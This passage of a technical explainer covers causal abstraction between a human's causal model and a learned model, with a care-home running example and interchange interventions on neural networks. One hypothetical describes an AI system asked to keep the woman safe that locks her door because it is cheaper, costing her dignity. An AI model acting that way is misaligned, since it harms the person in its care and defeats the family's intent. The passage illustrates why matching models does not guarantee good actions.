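After marginalizing D, the family can no longer represent interventions on it. They also merge two mechanisms that H keeps separate, how the move affects her dignity and how her dignity affects what she says. Suppose the family finds a better care home, where she would keep her dignity with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3. This changes one number in H but two entries in the reduced model's table, from 0.62 to 0.74 and from 0.22 to 0.34. Someone who had only the reduced model could not calculate the new values from the old ones.

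*Do Not Marginalize Mechanisms, Rather Consolidate!* (Willig, Zečević and colleagues, 2023) offers an alternative to marginalization for people who want fewer variables but still want to intervene on some of those they remove. Its example is a row of five dominoes. Marginalizing the middle three leaves a model that can predict the last domino from the first but can't represent someone holding the third in place. *Consolidation* replaces the equations with a function ρ that takes the noise and the list of interventions and returns the values of the variables of interest. For the dominoes, this function can be very short. The last domino copies the nearest one that someone held or pushed, or the first if nobody touched the row.

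The consolidated model must give the same distribution as the original under every intervention on a list chosen in advance. Such a function always exists, since one could compute it by running the original model. Consolidating with no interventions on the list gives ordinary marginalization. If the family keeps the two interventions on D, the probabilities of C = 1 are:

| | D not set | do(D = 1) | do(D = 0) |
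|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, S = 1 | 0.62 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A = 1, S = 0 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| A = 0, S = 1 | 0.82 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A = 0, S = 0 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

However, ρ is a black box and no longer shows which variable affects which. Someone who wants to set a variable that ρ computes must also use ρ's list of interventions, because overwriting only that output would leave the other outputs inconsistent with it.

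Consolidation still lets us ask about D in the human's model, but it doesn't create a counterpart for D in L. Suppose an action represented in L, such as retraining the care home's staff, gave C the probabilities in the do(D = 1) column. The models would then match if ω translated this action to do(D = 1). But an action that only taught the woman to give cheerful answers could produce the same probabilities. Since τ doesn't compute D, checking the square cannot distinguish the two actions.

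### Human models with feedback

People's models of the world often contain feedback. For example, the price of a product affects how much of it people buy, which in turn affects the price. In a model with such cycles, there may be no definite value to substitute for a removed variable. Suppose the family believed that the woman keeps her dignity exactly when she keeps her confidence, and vice versa. Both variables could then be 1 or both could be 0, whatever the noise, so the equation for C would have no definite value of D to use.

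Bongers and colleagues therefore require the removed variables to be *uniquely solvable* as a group. Their equations must have exactly one solution for every setting of the group's parents outside it and almost every value of the noise. Substituting this solution into the remaining equations gives a smaller model that agrees with the original about the remaining variables, including under interventions and in counterfactuals. Models without cycles always meet the condition. It is sufficient but not necessary, since a loop with several solutions can be removed safely if it affects none of the remaining variables.

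Sometimes no smaller model exists. Bongers and colleagues give an example with three variables and no noise:

$$X_1 = X_1 + X_2 + X_3, \qquad X_2 = X_2, \qquad X_3 = 0$$

The first equation can hold only if $X_2 + X_3 = 0$, so the model has no solution if someone sets both $X_2$ and $X_3$ to 1. But any model that contains only $X_2$ and $X_3$ has a solution once both are set, so no such model can reproduce the original's behaviour.

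Unique solvability does not guarantee that the new arrows follow the graph rules above. In another of their examples, $X_1$ is noise, $X_3 = X_3$ and $X_4 = X_3$. The equation for $X_2$ is $X_2 = 1$ if $X_1$ and $X_3$ are equal, and $X_2 = X_2 + 1$ if they differ. Since $X_2 = X_2 + 1$ has no solution, $X_3$ must equal $X_1$. Removing $X_2$ and $X_3$ together leaves $X_4 = X_1$, which has an arrow from $X_1$ to $X_4$, although the original graph had no directed path between them. To exclude such cases, Bongers and colleagues also require a unique solution for every part of the removed group that contains all its own ancestors within the group. The example fails this requirement because $X_3$ is such a part and every value of $X_3$ satisfies $X_3 = X_3$.

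A person's model is most convenient to work with when it is *simple*, meaning uniquely solvable for every subset of its variables. Removing any variables from a simple model leaves a model that is also simple.

### A full match implies a partial one

The first step leaves the family with a model of A, S and C. The second step is to check the square for every allowed intervention on L. For instance, if an edit to the address records translates to do(A = 1), L must then give (S, C) the same joint distribution as the reduced model does. In that distribution, she is safe with probability 0.9, and she says she is content with probability 0.62 if she is safe and 0.22 if she is not.

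If L had a counterpart for D, and all of H were an exact transformation of L, the reduced model would pass this test automatically. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that exact transformations are *transitive*, so if H is an exact transformation of L, and the reduced model is an exact transformation of H, then the reduced model is an exact transformation of L. The combined map first applies the map from L to H and then drops D.

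Theorem 10 applies only to a list of interventions that do not set D. If the full match also covers do(D = 1), one first removes that intervention from the list for H, along with every intervention on L that translates to it. The square still commutes for the remaining interventions. A full match therefore requires passing the partial test. If the reduced model fails the test, no counterpart for D found later could complete the same map into an exact transformation, as long as H stays the same.

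The converse is false, because different human models can have the same reduced model. Suppose the woman's daughter believes that moving to any care home would certainly take away her mother's dignity, and that dignity affects what her mother says less than it does in the family's model. The woman's son believes that the move wouldn't affect her dignity at all, and that old people in care homes simply complain more.

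| | P(D = 1) if A = 1 | P(D = 1) if A = 0 | P(C = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family's model H | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 + 0.4S + 0.4D |
| Daughter's model | 0 | 1 | 0.22 + 0.4S + 0.2D |
| Son's model | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.42 + 0.4S − 0.2A |

With the same equation for S, all three models reduce to the same table of probabilities for C. If L matches one of the reduced models, it matches them all. Here the models agree even on counterfactual questions about A, S and C, so no data on these three variables could settle the disagreement. But with the utility U = S + 2D, staying at home is better in the daughter's model and moving is better in the son's.

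More generally, Bongers and colleagues state that if two models agree on a set of variables under every intervention on that set, they also agree on any subset of it, but they may disagree on a larger set.

A match doesn't even show that the unmapped variable refers to anything. The woman's own model might have an arrow from the move to the company of her late husband's ghost, and another from the ghost's company to her contentment. Marginalizing the ghost's company leaves an arrow from the move to her contentment. L may well match this arrow, because a woman who believes in the ghost is less likely to say she is content once she thinks she has left it behind.

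### A failed match may be the person's mistake

The reduced human model inherits everything the person believes about N, including false beliefs, so the square can fail to commute even when the map is correct. For example, the value 0.62 in the table depends on the family's belief that the woman would keep her dignity in a care home with probability 0.3.

Suppose the home is better than they think, and the true probability is 0.7. L has no variable for dignity, but it has learned from many residents how content they say they are. For a woman in a care home, L gives C = 1 a probability of 0.78 if she is safe and 0.38 if she is not, while the reduced model gives 0.62 and 0.22. The square fails even though τ reads A, S and C from L without error, so searching for a better map would be a mistake. An investigator with enough freedom might even find a worse map that happens to reproduce the family's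 numbers.

The pattern of the mismatch gives some evidence about its source. If the family is wrong only about how likely she is to keep her dignity after a move, three things follow:

- The probabilities for a woman at home still match.
- In a care home, being safe still raises the probability of C = 1 by 0.4.
- In a care home, the probability of C = 1 lies between 0.5 and 0.9 if she is safe, because D adds between 0 and 0.4.

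If L gave 0.95 for a safe woman in a care home, no belief about the chance of keeping her dignity there could explain it. The fault would have to be in τ, L, or another part of H. A mismatch that fits the pattern is weaker evidence, because an error in τ, such as misreading polite phrases that only care home residents use, could produce the same numbers.

The family can also use the mismatch to correct their own model. If they trust τ, L and their other equations, they can solve 0.5 + 0.4p = 0.78 and revise the probability p to 0.7. But the daughter cannot correct her model in this way. In her model dignity adds at most 0.2, so p would have to be 0.8 to bring 0.62 to 0.78. She draws a different conclusion about her mother's dignity from the same evidence, because the evidence bears on D only through beliefs about how dignity affects C.

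### Consistency for single questions

A transformation is either exact or not, so in the example with the better care home, one false belief makes the whole transformation fail, even though L and the reduced model still agree on many questions. In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2024) define agreement for one question at a time, and call a question about probabilities a *query*, Q. The value of Q in the low-level model is the total probability of all the low-level outcomes that τ maps to the high-level outcome in question. The high-level model is *Q-τ consistent* with the low-level one if computing Q in the high-level model gives the same result.

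A query needs a counterpart on both sides before anyone can compare the answers. Xia and Bareinboim describe a nutrition study in which the coarse model has a variable for the calories in a dish, computed from its carbohydrates, fat and protein. The probability that a dish contains 5 grams of carbohydrates has no counterpart in the coarse model, because many mixtures of the three nutrients give the same number of calories. With a partial map, queries can also lack a counterpart in the other direction. For the better care home, the comparison looks like this:

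| Query | Human answer | L's answer | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(S = 1) under do(A = 1) | 0.9 | 0.9 | yes |
| P(C = 1) under do(A = 0, S = 1) | 0.82 | 0.82 | yes |
| P(C = 1) under do(A = 1, S = 1) | 0.62 | 0.78 | no |
| P(D = 1) under do(A = 1) | 0.3 in H | none | no comparison |

The first query passes because D has no effect on S. In general, false beliefs about N can make a query fail only if its answer in H depends on N.

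Consistency can also hold for every query in one of Pearl's layers and fail in the next. Xia and Bareinboim illustrate this with an invented cancer drug that patients take in two doses. Half of the patients are wealthy, and they are far more likely to take both doses. The drug helps only wealthy patients who take both. Among patients who choose to take both doses, 85.3 percent recover, but only 50 percent would recover if doctors made everyone take both.

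A simplified model drops wealth and combines the two doses into one variable, which is 1 if the patient takes both. The model treats the noise of this variable as independent of the noise of recovery, and gives treated patients a recovery probability of 0.853. It matches the detailed model on every observational query. But it also predicts that 85.3 percent would recover if everyone had to take both doses.

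This is the error that someone would make in the variant of the running example by removing D and then assuming independent noise. Wealth is a common cause of treatment and recovery. About 94 percent of the patients who choose to take both doses are wealthy, compared with half of all patients. Xia and Bareinboim also give a procedure that builds the coarse model from the detailed one and carries the noise over unchanged. The equations for treatment and recovery then share the noise variable that determines wealth, and the model gives the correct 50 percent for the intervention. (The procedure works only if τ meets their abstract invariance condition, which requires all the low-level settings behind a high-level value to have the same high-level effects.)

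Xia and Bareinboim call a coarse model a "partial" abstraction when it matches the detailed model on only some queries, so some questions about the coarse model's own variables can't be answered correctly with it. This differs from a partial map, in which some human variables have no counterpart, though the two can occur together. Xia and Bareinboim also show that a coarse model that matches the detailed one on a lower layer will almost never match it on a higher layer by chance. Agreement between L and the reduced human model on observations is therefore not a reason to expect agreement on interventions.

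### Listing the questions in advance

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* extends the idea by defining abstraction as a relation between two lists of queries, one for each model. It gives two kinds of definition, depending on the direction in which queries translate between the models.

A *downward abstraction* assigns a low-level query to each query on the high-level list. A high-level query can leave the value of an intervention open. For example, the family might ask how safe and how content the woman would be for any given setting of A. The corresponding query for L is what the fall detector and the recorded words would show for any given setting of the address records. For every setting of the address records, translating the setting with τ and then answering the family's query must give the same distribution as answering the low-level query and then translating the result. Constructive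 abstraction, which has a separate cluster for each human variable, is equivalent to a downward abstraction of this kind.

An *upward abstraction* starts from concrete queries about L, such as the effect of one edit to the address records, and assigns human queries to them. Several edits may correspond to the same human intervention, and others, such as a change to the thermostat, may correspond to none. Exact transformations are upward abstractions. If every human value has at least one corresponding low-level setting, filling in specific values turns a downward abstraction into an upward one. Both kinds are transitive, so the argument from a full match to a partial one works for both.

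Either kind can leave queries about L without a human counterpart, but both require every query on the human list to have a match in L, so the person has to shorten the list when some variables are unmapped. If the family includes only queries whose interventions and outcomes concern A, S and C, the definitions no longer require anything in L to correspond to D.

The family can do this without deleting D from H. Averaging over D in H gives the same answers to the listed queries as the reduced model. An upward abstraction with the shortened list is thus equivalent to the two-step construction, and it leaves H's separate mechanisms intact. When the family learns about the better care home, they can change the one probability for D and recompute the answers to every query on the list.

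## Whether an intervention on a mapped variable has one definite effect

The comparison of queries for the better care home used a single probability from L, 0.82, that the woman says she is content if she stays at home and somebody makes her safe. But L has no variable S, so an intervention can set S only through the many low-level variables from which τ computes it. Many combinations of their values yield S = 1, and each is called a *realization* of S = 1. If different realizations lead to different probabilities of C = 1, the family's question has no single answer in L.

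### The abstract invariance condition

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, state a condition on L and τ that rules this out. Take two states of L, x and x′, that τ translates to the same human state. For each mapped variable V, let $f_V(x, u)$ be the values that L's equations give the variables in V's cluster when the noise is u and the parents of those variables have their values from x. L satisfies the *abstract invariance condition* if

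$$\tau_V\big(f_V(x, u)\big) = \tau_V\big(f_V(x', u)\big)$$

for every such pair of states, every u and every V. So two realizations of the same human values must have the same effects on the human variables. They may differ in any effect that τ ignores.

The condition is stricter than a comparison of probabilities because it must hold for every setting of the noise. Suppose two drugs each cure half of all patients, but not the same half. Merging them into one variable, "took a drug", violates the condition because some patients recover only with the first drug. But half of all patients would recover whichever drug everyone took, and whether a transformation is exact depends only on such probabilities. So the condition is sufficient, but not necessary, for an intervention to have one definite distribution of effects.

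The standard example of a violation is total cholesterol in the blood, which doctors once considered an important factor in heart disease. Rubenstein and colleagues describe experiments that used diets to raise or lower patients' total cholesterol. Higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease in some experiments and increased it in others. According to the current consensus, the total combines two kinds of cholesterol with opposite effects, LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. A diet can raise the total by raising either one.

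Xia and Bareinboim turn this into a small model. LDL and HDL are each either high (1) or low (0), and total cholesterol is their sum. A person gets heart disease if LDL is high and HDL is low, except that noise reverses the outcome in 10 percent of cases.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |

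Setting the total to 0 or 2 has one definite effect, because each of these values has only one realization. A total of 1 has two realizations, which give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a model that contains only the total cannot match both. Beckers and Halpern warn against replacing variables with their sum if settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

A violation can go unnoticed until someone intervenes. In *Phenomenological Causality* (2022), Janzing and Garrido Mejia give the example of today's air temperature and its influence on tomorrow's. The temperature right around a thermometer is normally almost the same as the region's average, so in passive observation it hardly matters which one "temperature" refers to. But heating the small volume of air around the thermometer has a negligible effect on tomorrow's weather, while warming the whole region would have a large one.

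The condition is also hard to check directly, because researchers rarely know the true low-level model. Xia and Bareinboim add that any method that compresses data violates the condition if the discarded information affects something downstream.

### Human variables that can only be set together

Overlap between clusters can cause the same ambiguity. In Beckers and Halpern's 100 × 100 grid, the counts of black pixels in the upper half and in the left half both include the upper left quarter. Someone could set the upper count to 2,500 by blackening only the upper left quarter or only the upper right quarter. If half the pixels in the lower left quarter are black, the left count is 3,750 in the first case and 1,250 in the second. Setting the upper count therefore has no definite effect on the left count.

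Beckers and Halpern deal with this by allowing only interventions that set every pixel in both halves. Such an intervention translates to setting both counts at once, to any pair of values that some pattern of pixels can produce. It may also set any of the pixels in the lower right quarter, which affects neither count.

For simplicity, the human model leaves out anything that the pixels might affect, such as what a viewer perceives. If it included the viewer, even setting both counts together might have no definite effect on what the viewer sees, because one pattern could look like a face and another with the same counts could look like random dots.

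Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe a more everyday case. The hours a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else add up to 24, so nobody can work an extra hour without taking it from something else. The effect of more work on health therefore can't be separated from the effect of less sleep or less exercise. The constraint holds by definition, so an experimenter can't remove it by changing a mechanism.

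### Grab rails and a locked door

In the running example, suppose that the cluster for S records what protects the woman from accidents as well as the fall detector's readings. If she stays at home, there are two ways to secure S = 1. Her family can fit grab rails, or they can lock the front door so that she never goes out alone. Rails have no effect on her dignity, so D is still 1 with probability 0.8. Suppose that a locked door lowers this probability to 0.1. Then the equation for C gives

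$$\text{rails: } 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.82$$
$$\text{locked door: } 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.54$$

L has no variable for dignity, but it may have learned from many other households that people behind locked doors are less likely to say they are content. If so, L predicts 0.82 for one realization of S = 1 and 0.54 for the other, and the abstract invariance condition fails.

H gives only 0.82. In H, do(S = 1) replaces the equation for S and leaves the equation for D unchanged, so whoever carries out the intervention must make the woman safe without changing how her dignity is determined. Rails meet this condition, but the locked door doesn't. The family cannot express the condition in terms of the mapped variables because it is about D. Both actions give A and S the same values, since she is at home and safe either way.

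A condition about C cannot replace it, because someone who locked the door could also coax her into giving cheerful answers and so bring the probability of C = 1 back to 0.82.

The two actions have different effects on the mapped variables only because D affects one of them. If the woman never talked about how she felt, and H contained only A, S and D, rails and the locked door would have the same effects on every mapped variable. The abstract invariance condition would hold, and the square would commute for both actions. But the condition covers only predictions about the mapped variables. The probability that she keeps her dignity would still be 0.8 with rails and 0.1 with the locked door, which matters a great deal to a family whose utility counts dignity twice.

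### Choosing a variable with a definite effect

One response is to replace the ambiguous variable. Researchers predicting heart disease, for example, can keep LDL and HDL as separate variables. In other cases a suitable summary exists, but it differs from the obvious one.

Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf (2018), in *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series*, construct such a summary for two quantities that change over time:

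$$X_{t+1} = \alpha X_t + \text{noise}, \qquad Y_{t+1} = \beta X_t + \gamma Y_t + \text{noise}$$

Substituting the equation for Y into itself again and again gives

$$Y_t = \beta\,(X_{t-1} + \gamma X_{t-2} + \gamma^2 X_{t-3} + \dots) + \text{noise}$$

The whole history of X affects $Y_t$ only through the weighted sum in brackets. Two interventions may set the X's to entirely different sequences, but if the weighted sums are equal, so are the effects on $Y_t$. An ordinary average doesn't have this property. If γ = 0.5, raising X by 8 at time t − 1 adds 8 to the weighted sum, whereas raising it by 8 at time t − 4 adds only 1. Both changes have the same effect on the average. (The paper exchanges β and γ partway through; the formula here follows its opening equations.)

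Janzing and colleagues prove that every weighted sum of Y's has a matching weighted sum of X's, and the two sums form an exact transformation of the original model. The weights in the matching sum usually differ from one effect to another, so there may be no single summary of X that is right for everything X influences.

In the running example, the family could replace S with a variable that has three values: unsafe, safe and free to go out, and safe behind a locked door. The effect on C would then be definite, unless someone found a third way to make her safe. But the family would have to notice that the lock matters before giving it a separate value. If C were missing from the model, the mapped variables would give them no reason to make this distinction.

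### Restricting the allowed interventions

The family can also keep S and exclude the locked door from the allowed interventions on L. Rails are then the only intervention that translates to do(S = 1), and both routes around the square give 0.82. Rubenstein and colleagues put the light switch out of reach in their example for a similar reason. If the switch controlled both bulbs, flipping it would change more than do($B_1$ = 0) does.

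Restricting the allowed interventions can leave a model that describes only a very limited situation. Beckers and Halpern's coarse model of three bits, with $Y_1 = \mathrm{OR}(X_1, X_3)$ and $Y_2 = \mathrm{OR}(X_2, X_3)$, is an abstraction if every allowed intervention sets $X_3$ to 0, because $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are then copies of $X_1$ and $X_2$. But this restriction excludes even the null intervention, in which nobody interferes, so the coarse model describes the system only while someone holds $X_3$ at 0.

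When a variable is unmapped, the harder problem is deciding what to exclude. The family rules out the lock because of its effect on D, but they have to write the rule in terms of something L represents, such as the state of the front door. A system forbidden only to lock the door might hide her shoes or arrange for a sedative. The family can avoid this by allowing only actions they have checked, but then they lose any good action they didn't think of. In either case, the match between the models gives no information about what happens if the system does something outside the allowed set.

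### Treating the intervention as a mixture

Xia and Bareinboim propose to keep the ambiguous variable and change what it means to set it. In their account, setting a human variable to a value v means drawing one of the realizations of v at random. The probability of drawing a realization c is

$$P(\sigma = c) = P\big(c \mid \tau(c) = v,\ \mathrm{pa},\ u^c\big)$$

Here pa stands for the values of the human variable's parents, and $u^c$ for the part of the noise that the variable shares with other human variables. Each realization gets the probability it has when nobody intervenes, given pa and $u^c$. This is a *soft intervention*, one that replaces an equation with a probability distribution instead of a constant.

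Their main example has two insurance companies, which are equally common. Each sells three plans:

| | Share of company 1's plans | Share of company 2's plans | Probability that a claim succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 (cheap) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Plan 2 (cheap) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Plan 3 (expensive) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A data scientist records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive, so "cheap" covers two plans with very different effects. At company 1, four out of five cheap plans are plan 1, so if a customer gets a cheap plan, the probability that a claim succeeds is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At company 2, it is 0.26.

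For both companies together, Xia and Bareinboim give 0.596. That figure assigns the companies weights of 0.7 and 0.3, although the example makes them equally common. With equal weights the answer is 0.50. (An appendix contains the opposite slip. It makes company 1's share 0.7 and then calculates 0.50 as though the shares were equal.)

They call a human model of this kind a *projected abstraction*, and their algorithm constructs it from L and τ as follows:

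1. Split each low-level variable into a part that τ keeps and a part that it discards. For an insurance plan, τ keeps the price category and discards which of the two cheap plans it is.
2. Turn the discarded part into noise, with the probabilities given by the formula above.
3. To compute a human variable, put the two parts of its causes back together, apply L's equations, and translate the result with τ.

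This procedure turns parts of variables into noise, much as marginalization does with whole variables. Xia and Bareinboim prove that all observational, interventional and counterfactual queries have the same answers in the resulting model as in L, provided that interventions on L use the random draw.

The causal graph may need extra arrows. In the insurance example, the company originally affects the claim only through the plan. Once the model records only the price category, the company also affects the claim directly, because it determines which cheap plan a customer is likely to have. In general, if X is a variable that violates the abstract invariance condition, the graph needs the following additions:

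| The graph has | Add |
|---|---|
| Z → X → Y | Z → Y |
| Z ↔ X → Y | Z ↔ Y and X ↔ Y |
| Z ← X → Y | Z ↔ Y |

The double-headed arrows represent shared noise, as they do after marginalization. In the last row, Z and Y share noise because both depend on the discarded part of X. Xia and Bareinboim show that, in general, none of these arrows can be left out.

They also tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits. The digit influenced the colour of the image, a label recorded the colour, and τ kept only whether the image was light or dark. A neural network restricted to the graph without the extra arrow failed to learn the effect of the shade on the label. When the graph included the arrow, the network's error fell as the amount of data grew.

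In the running example, suppose that rails have been the reason for safety in three out of four homes where a woman like this one is safe, and a locked door in the fourth. The projected abstraction then gives

$$P(C = 1 \mid \mathrm{do}(A = 0, S = 1)) = 0.75 \times 0.82 + 0.25 \times 0.54 = 0.75$$

The first row of the table requires an arrow from A to C, but the reduced human model already has one from removing D. That arrow now represents two influences. Moving to a care home affects her dignity and also changes which methods people are likely to use to keep her safe.

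Xia and Bareinboim considered other ways of resolving the ambiguity. One was to use the lowest or highest probability that the realizations allow (0.54 or 0.82 here). They rejected this because people who ask about an intervention are unlikely to mean such an extreme. Another was to use the realization that each individual would have had anyway. If a woman's home already has rails, do(S = 1) would then mean rails. But if she would otherwise be unsafe, there is no such realization, and that is when the family most needs an answer. Researchers would also need to know the noise behind each realization, which they usually can't observe.

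### When an agent chooses the realization

The weights in a projected abstraction describe how realizations came about in the past. An agent that decides how to bring about S = 1 changes them. Suppose the family calculates a probability of 0.75 and asks an AI system to make the woman safe. The correct probability is 0.82 if the system fits rails and 0.54 if it locks the door. If locks are cheaper and the system is trying to save money, it will lock the door.

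The theorem about projected abstractions remains true in this case, but it concerns a different intervention, one that picks rails or a lock at random with the old weights. If many families used the same system, new data would eventually correct the weights, but only after the system had already locked doors. For example, if it locked the door in nine out of ten homes, the figure for do(S = 1) would drop to 0.57.

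The time series of Janzing and colleagues also shows how far past frequencies can mislead. Suppose that α and γ are both 0.5 and β is 1. In observed data, when X is higher by 1, Y is higher by 2/3 on average. But if someone permanently raises X by 1, Y rises by 2. Without intervention, a high value of X tends to follow lower ones, because X drifts back towards its average. An intervention that keeps X high produces a history that rarely occurs otherwise. Both histories end in the same value of X, but they have very different effects on Y.

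*Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a cruder version of the same idea, in which setting a total means waiting until it has the desired value. The paper argues that this "mistakes a sampling technique for an experimental intervention". If the total and the outcome shared a cause, the total would seem to have an effect even if it had none.

Projected abstractions avoid this error because they take the effect of each realization from an intervention and use past frequencies only as weights. But two other points that Tsao and colleagues make apply to them. First, an ordinary intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes, while in a projected abstraction the company still influences which cheap plan a customer gets. Second, past data may contain no example of what someone now wants to do. If nobody has used a tracking bracelet to keep an old person safe,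 the formula gives the bracelet a weight of zero, even if the system is about to order one.

The mixture is appropriate when the realizations will keep coming about in the same way. If a city pays for home safety in thousands of households and leaves the choice of method to the same contractors, 0.75 may be a good estimate of the share of women who will say they are content. That figure is a poor guide for a family that can find out, or decide, which method the contractor will use.

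### Specifying how to carry out the intervention

Tsao and colleagues argue that every claim about the effect of a total depends on an assumption, stated or not, about how someone sets its components. They propose stating the assumption as a probability distribution over the components for each value of the total. They trace the concern to the statistician Donald Rubin, who in 1986 required the outcome of a treatment to be the same whatever mechanism assigns it.

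In their linear model, a total T is the sum of components $T_1, \dots, T_k$ with weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$, and one more unit of $T_j$ raises the outcome by $b_j$. The distribution has to meet three conditions:

- The intervention cuts the components off from their usual causes.
- The components always add up to the chosen total.
- One more unit of the total has the same effect whatever the total was before.

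If $d_j$ is the average change in $T_j$ when the total rises by 1, the effect on the outcome is

$$b_1 d_1 + b_2 d_2 + \dots + b_k d_k, \qquad \text{where } w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots + w_k d_k = 1$$

In one of their simulations, two components have equal weights of 1 and effects of 1 and 2 on the outcome. The effect of raising their weighted sum by one unit depends on how the components change. If the unit is divided evenly between them, the outcome rises by 1.5. If the first component rises by 2 and the second falls by 1, the outcome doesn't change. If the first falls by 2 and the second rises by 3, the outcome rises by 4.

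The effect is the same for every division only if each $b_j$ is the same multiple of $w_j$. This is a linear version of the abstract invariance condition, and Tsao and colleagues consider it a strong assumption. It would mean, for example, that an extra year of kindergarten has the same effect on wages as an extra year of high school.

Their paper is mainly about a common method for estimating effects without an experiment. Researchers look for an *instrument*, a variable that changes the treatment and is related to the outcome only through the treatment. One well-known study used people's quarter of birth as an instrument for the effect of education on wages. Tsao and colleagues show that the estimate is correct for an intervention that changes the components in the same proportions as the instrument does. In the example with two components, an instrument that affects both equally gives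 an estimate of 1.5, but a government planning to expand only the second component should expect an effect of 2.

The family can apply this remedy by defining do(S = 1) as fitting rails, which gives a probability of 0.82. They could also define it as the system's policy. If that policy is to fit rails in 95 percent of cases and lock the door in the rest, the probability is 0.81. But then they have to know the policy, and it must not depend on anything else that affects C. If the system locked the door mainly for women who were already unhappy, locking the door would seem to do more harm than it does.

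A definition of this kind has to refer to things in L, such as rails and doors. It gives do(S = 1) a definite effect on C, but L still contains no information about D. The family can choose the right definition only if they already know that rails don't affect her dignity.

### When effects depend on the available actions

So far, it has been clear which variable each action was meant to set, even if the action also affected others. Janzing and Garrido Mejia argue that this is often unclear. An action counts as an intervention on X if it affects other variables only through X. But checking this requires knowing which variables X affects, and interventions were supposed to define "affects".

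If a box has several knobs and several voltmeters, its wiring may show which voltage each knob controls. Gross national product has no such wiring to inspect, and it is debatable which policies would count as interventions on it and which as interventions on something else.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia propose first choosing a set of *elementary actions*, then drawing the causal graph so that each action changes the mechanism of only one variable. The choice of elementary actions can determine which way an arrow points.

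The running example can illustrate this if we score safety and dignity. Suppose rails raise safety by 2, visits from friends raise dignity by 2, and a locked door raises safety by 2 but lowers dignity by 2.

| Elementary actions | How the locked door counts | Arrow |
|---|---|---|
| locked door, visits | intervention on safety | safety → dignity |
| locked door, rails | intervention on dignity | dignity → safety |
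| rails, visits | both actions at once, with visits reduced | none |

In the first row, visits change only dignity, so they are the intervention on dignity. The locked door must then be an intervention on safety, and its effect on dignity requires an arrow from safety to dignity. In the second row, rails are the intervention on safety instead, and the arrow runs from dignity to safety. The third row matches H, which has no arrow between safety and dignity. For a family that thinks in terms of rails and visits, locking the door changes safety and dignity separately.

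All three graphs are correct about the actions they were drawn for. A person and an AI system with different tools could therefore draw different arrows between the same two variables without disagreeing about the result of any action. For example, a system that controls only door locks and the visiting schedule would have reason to treat safety as a cause of lost dignity, if it had a variable for dignity. But each graph can mislead someone who uses it to predict the effects of a new action. According to the first, fitting rails should lower dignity, and according to the second, a visit from friends should make the woman less safe.

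Janzing and Garrido Mejia mention a simpler option, which is to treat only the knobs as variables that anyone can set and to stop asking how the quantities inside the box affect one another. The family would then stop asking L about do(S = 1) and ask instead what happens if they fit rails and what happens if they lock the door. Each of these two questions has one definite answer for C. Janzing and Garrido Mejia object that this gives up any causal understanding of what happens inside the box. In practice, the family would need a separate prediction for every new action and could no longer reason from what they believe about safety in general.

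## Testing a partial map on a trained neural network

A family can ask L about rails and doors only if somebody knows which parts of L represent them. When L is a trained neural network, a researcher starts with a huge number of activations (the numbers the network computes between its input and its output) and a guess about which of them represent a given human variable. To test the guess, the researcher has to change those activations and see what happens, but nobody knows in advance which values would represent S = 1.

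### Interchange interventions

An *interchange intervention* solves this problem by copying the numbers from another run of the same network. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. Their hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the sum at some location, and then adds z. The test has five steps:

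1. Run the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, such as (4, 5, 6), and record the activations at the location.
3. Run it on the base input again, but replace the activations at the location with the recorded ones and let the network compute the rest.
4. Do the same in the high-level model. The source gives 4 + 5 = 9, and adding the base input's 3 gives 12.
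5. Compare the two outputs.

If the location doesn't affect the calculation, the network still outputs 6. If the outputs agree for every pair of inputs, and a second location passes the same test for z, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network.

In the running example, suppose a network predicts what the woman will say, and a researcher suspects that one location holds S. The base input describes a woman who is at home and unsafe, so the reduced human model gives C = 1 a probability of 0.42. The source input describes a woman who is safe in a care home. If the location holds only S, swapping in its value from the source input should raise the network's prediction to 0.82. If it holds both S and A, the swap also moves her to the care home, and the prediction should be 0.62.

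The source input also determines the realization. If the source household kept its door locked, the prediction would be 0.54, because this L violates the abstract invariance condition.

An older method is to train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to read a variable from the activations. A probe can succeed even when the network doesn't use the variable. Geiger and colleagues construct a network that adds x, y, and z. It has three inner values, x + y, x + y + z, and z, and its output copies only the second. A probe can read x + y perfectly from the first value, but replacing that value doesn't change the output.

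### Scoring an imperfect match

Trained networks rarely pass for every pair of inputs. In their later paper on the theory, Geiger and colleagues therefore define an *approximate transformation*, which adds three choices to the commuting square:

- a distance between the results of the two routes;
- a probability distribution over interventions;
- a statistic, such as the average, that summarizes the distances.

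In the better care home, L's probability of C = 1 was 0.16 higher than the reduced human model's, whether or not she was safe. The *total variation distance* between the two models, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, is 0.16 under do(A = 1) and 0 under do(A = 0). The average error is 0.08 if half of the test interventions move her to the home, but 0.016 if only one in ten does. The maximum is 0.16 in both cases. A low average may therefore only mean that the testers rarely tried the intervention the family is considering.

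The usual score for neural networks is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of input pairs for which the network and the high-level model give the same output after the swap.

### The 2021 experiment

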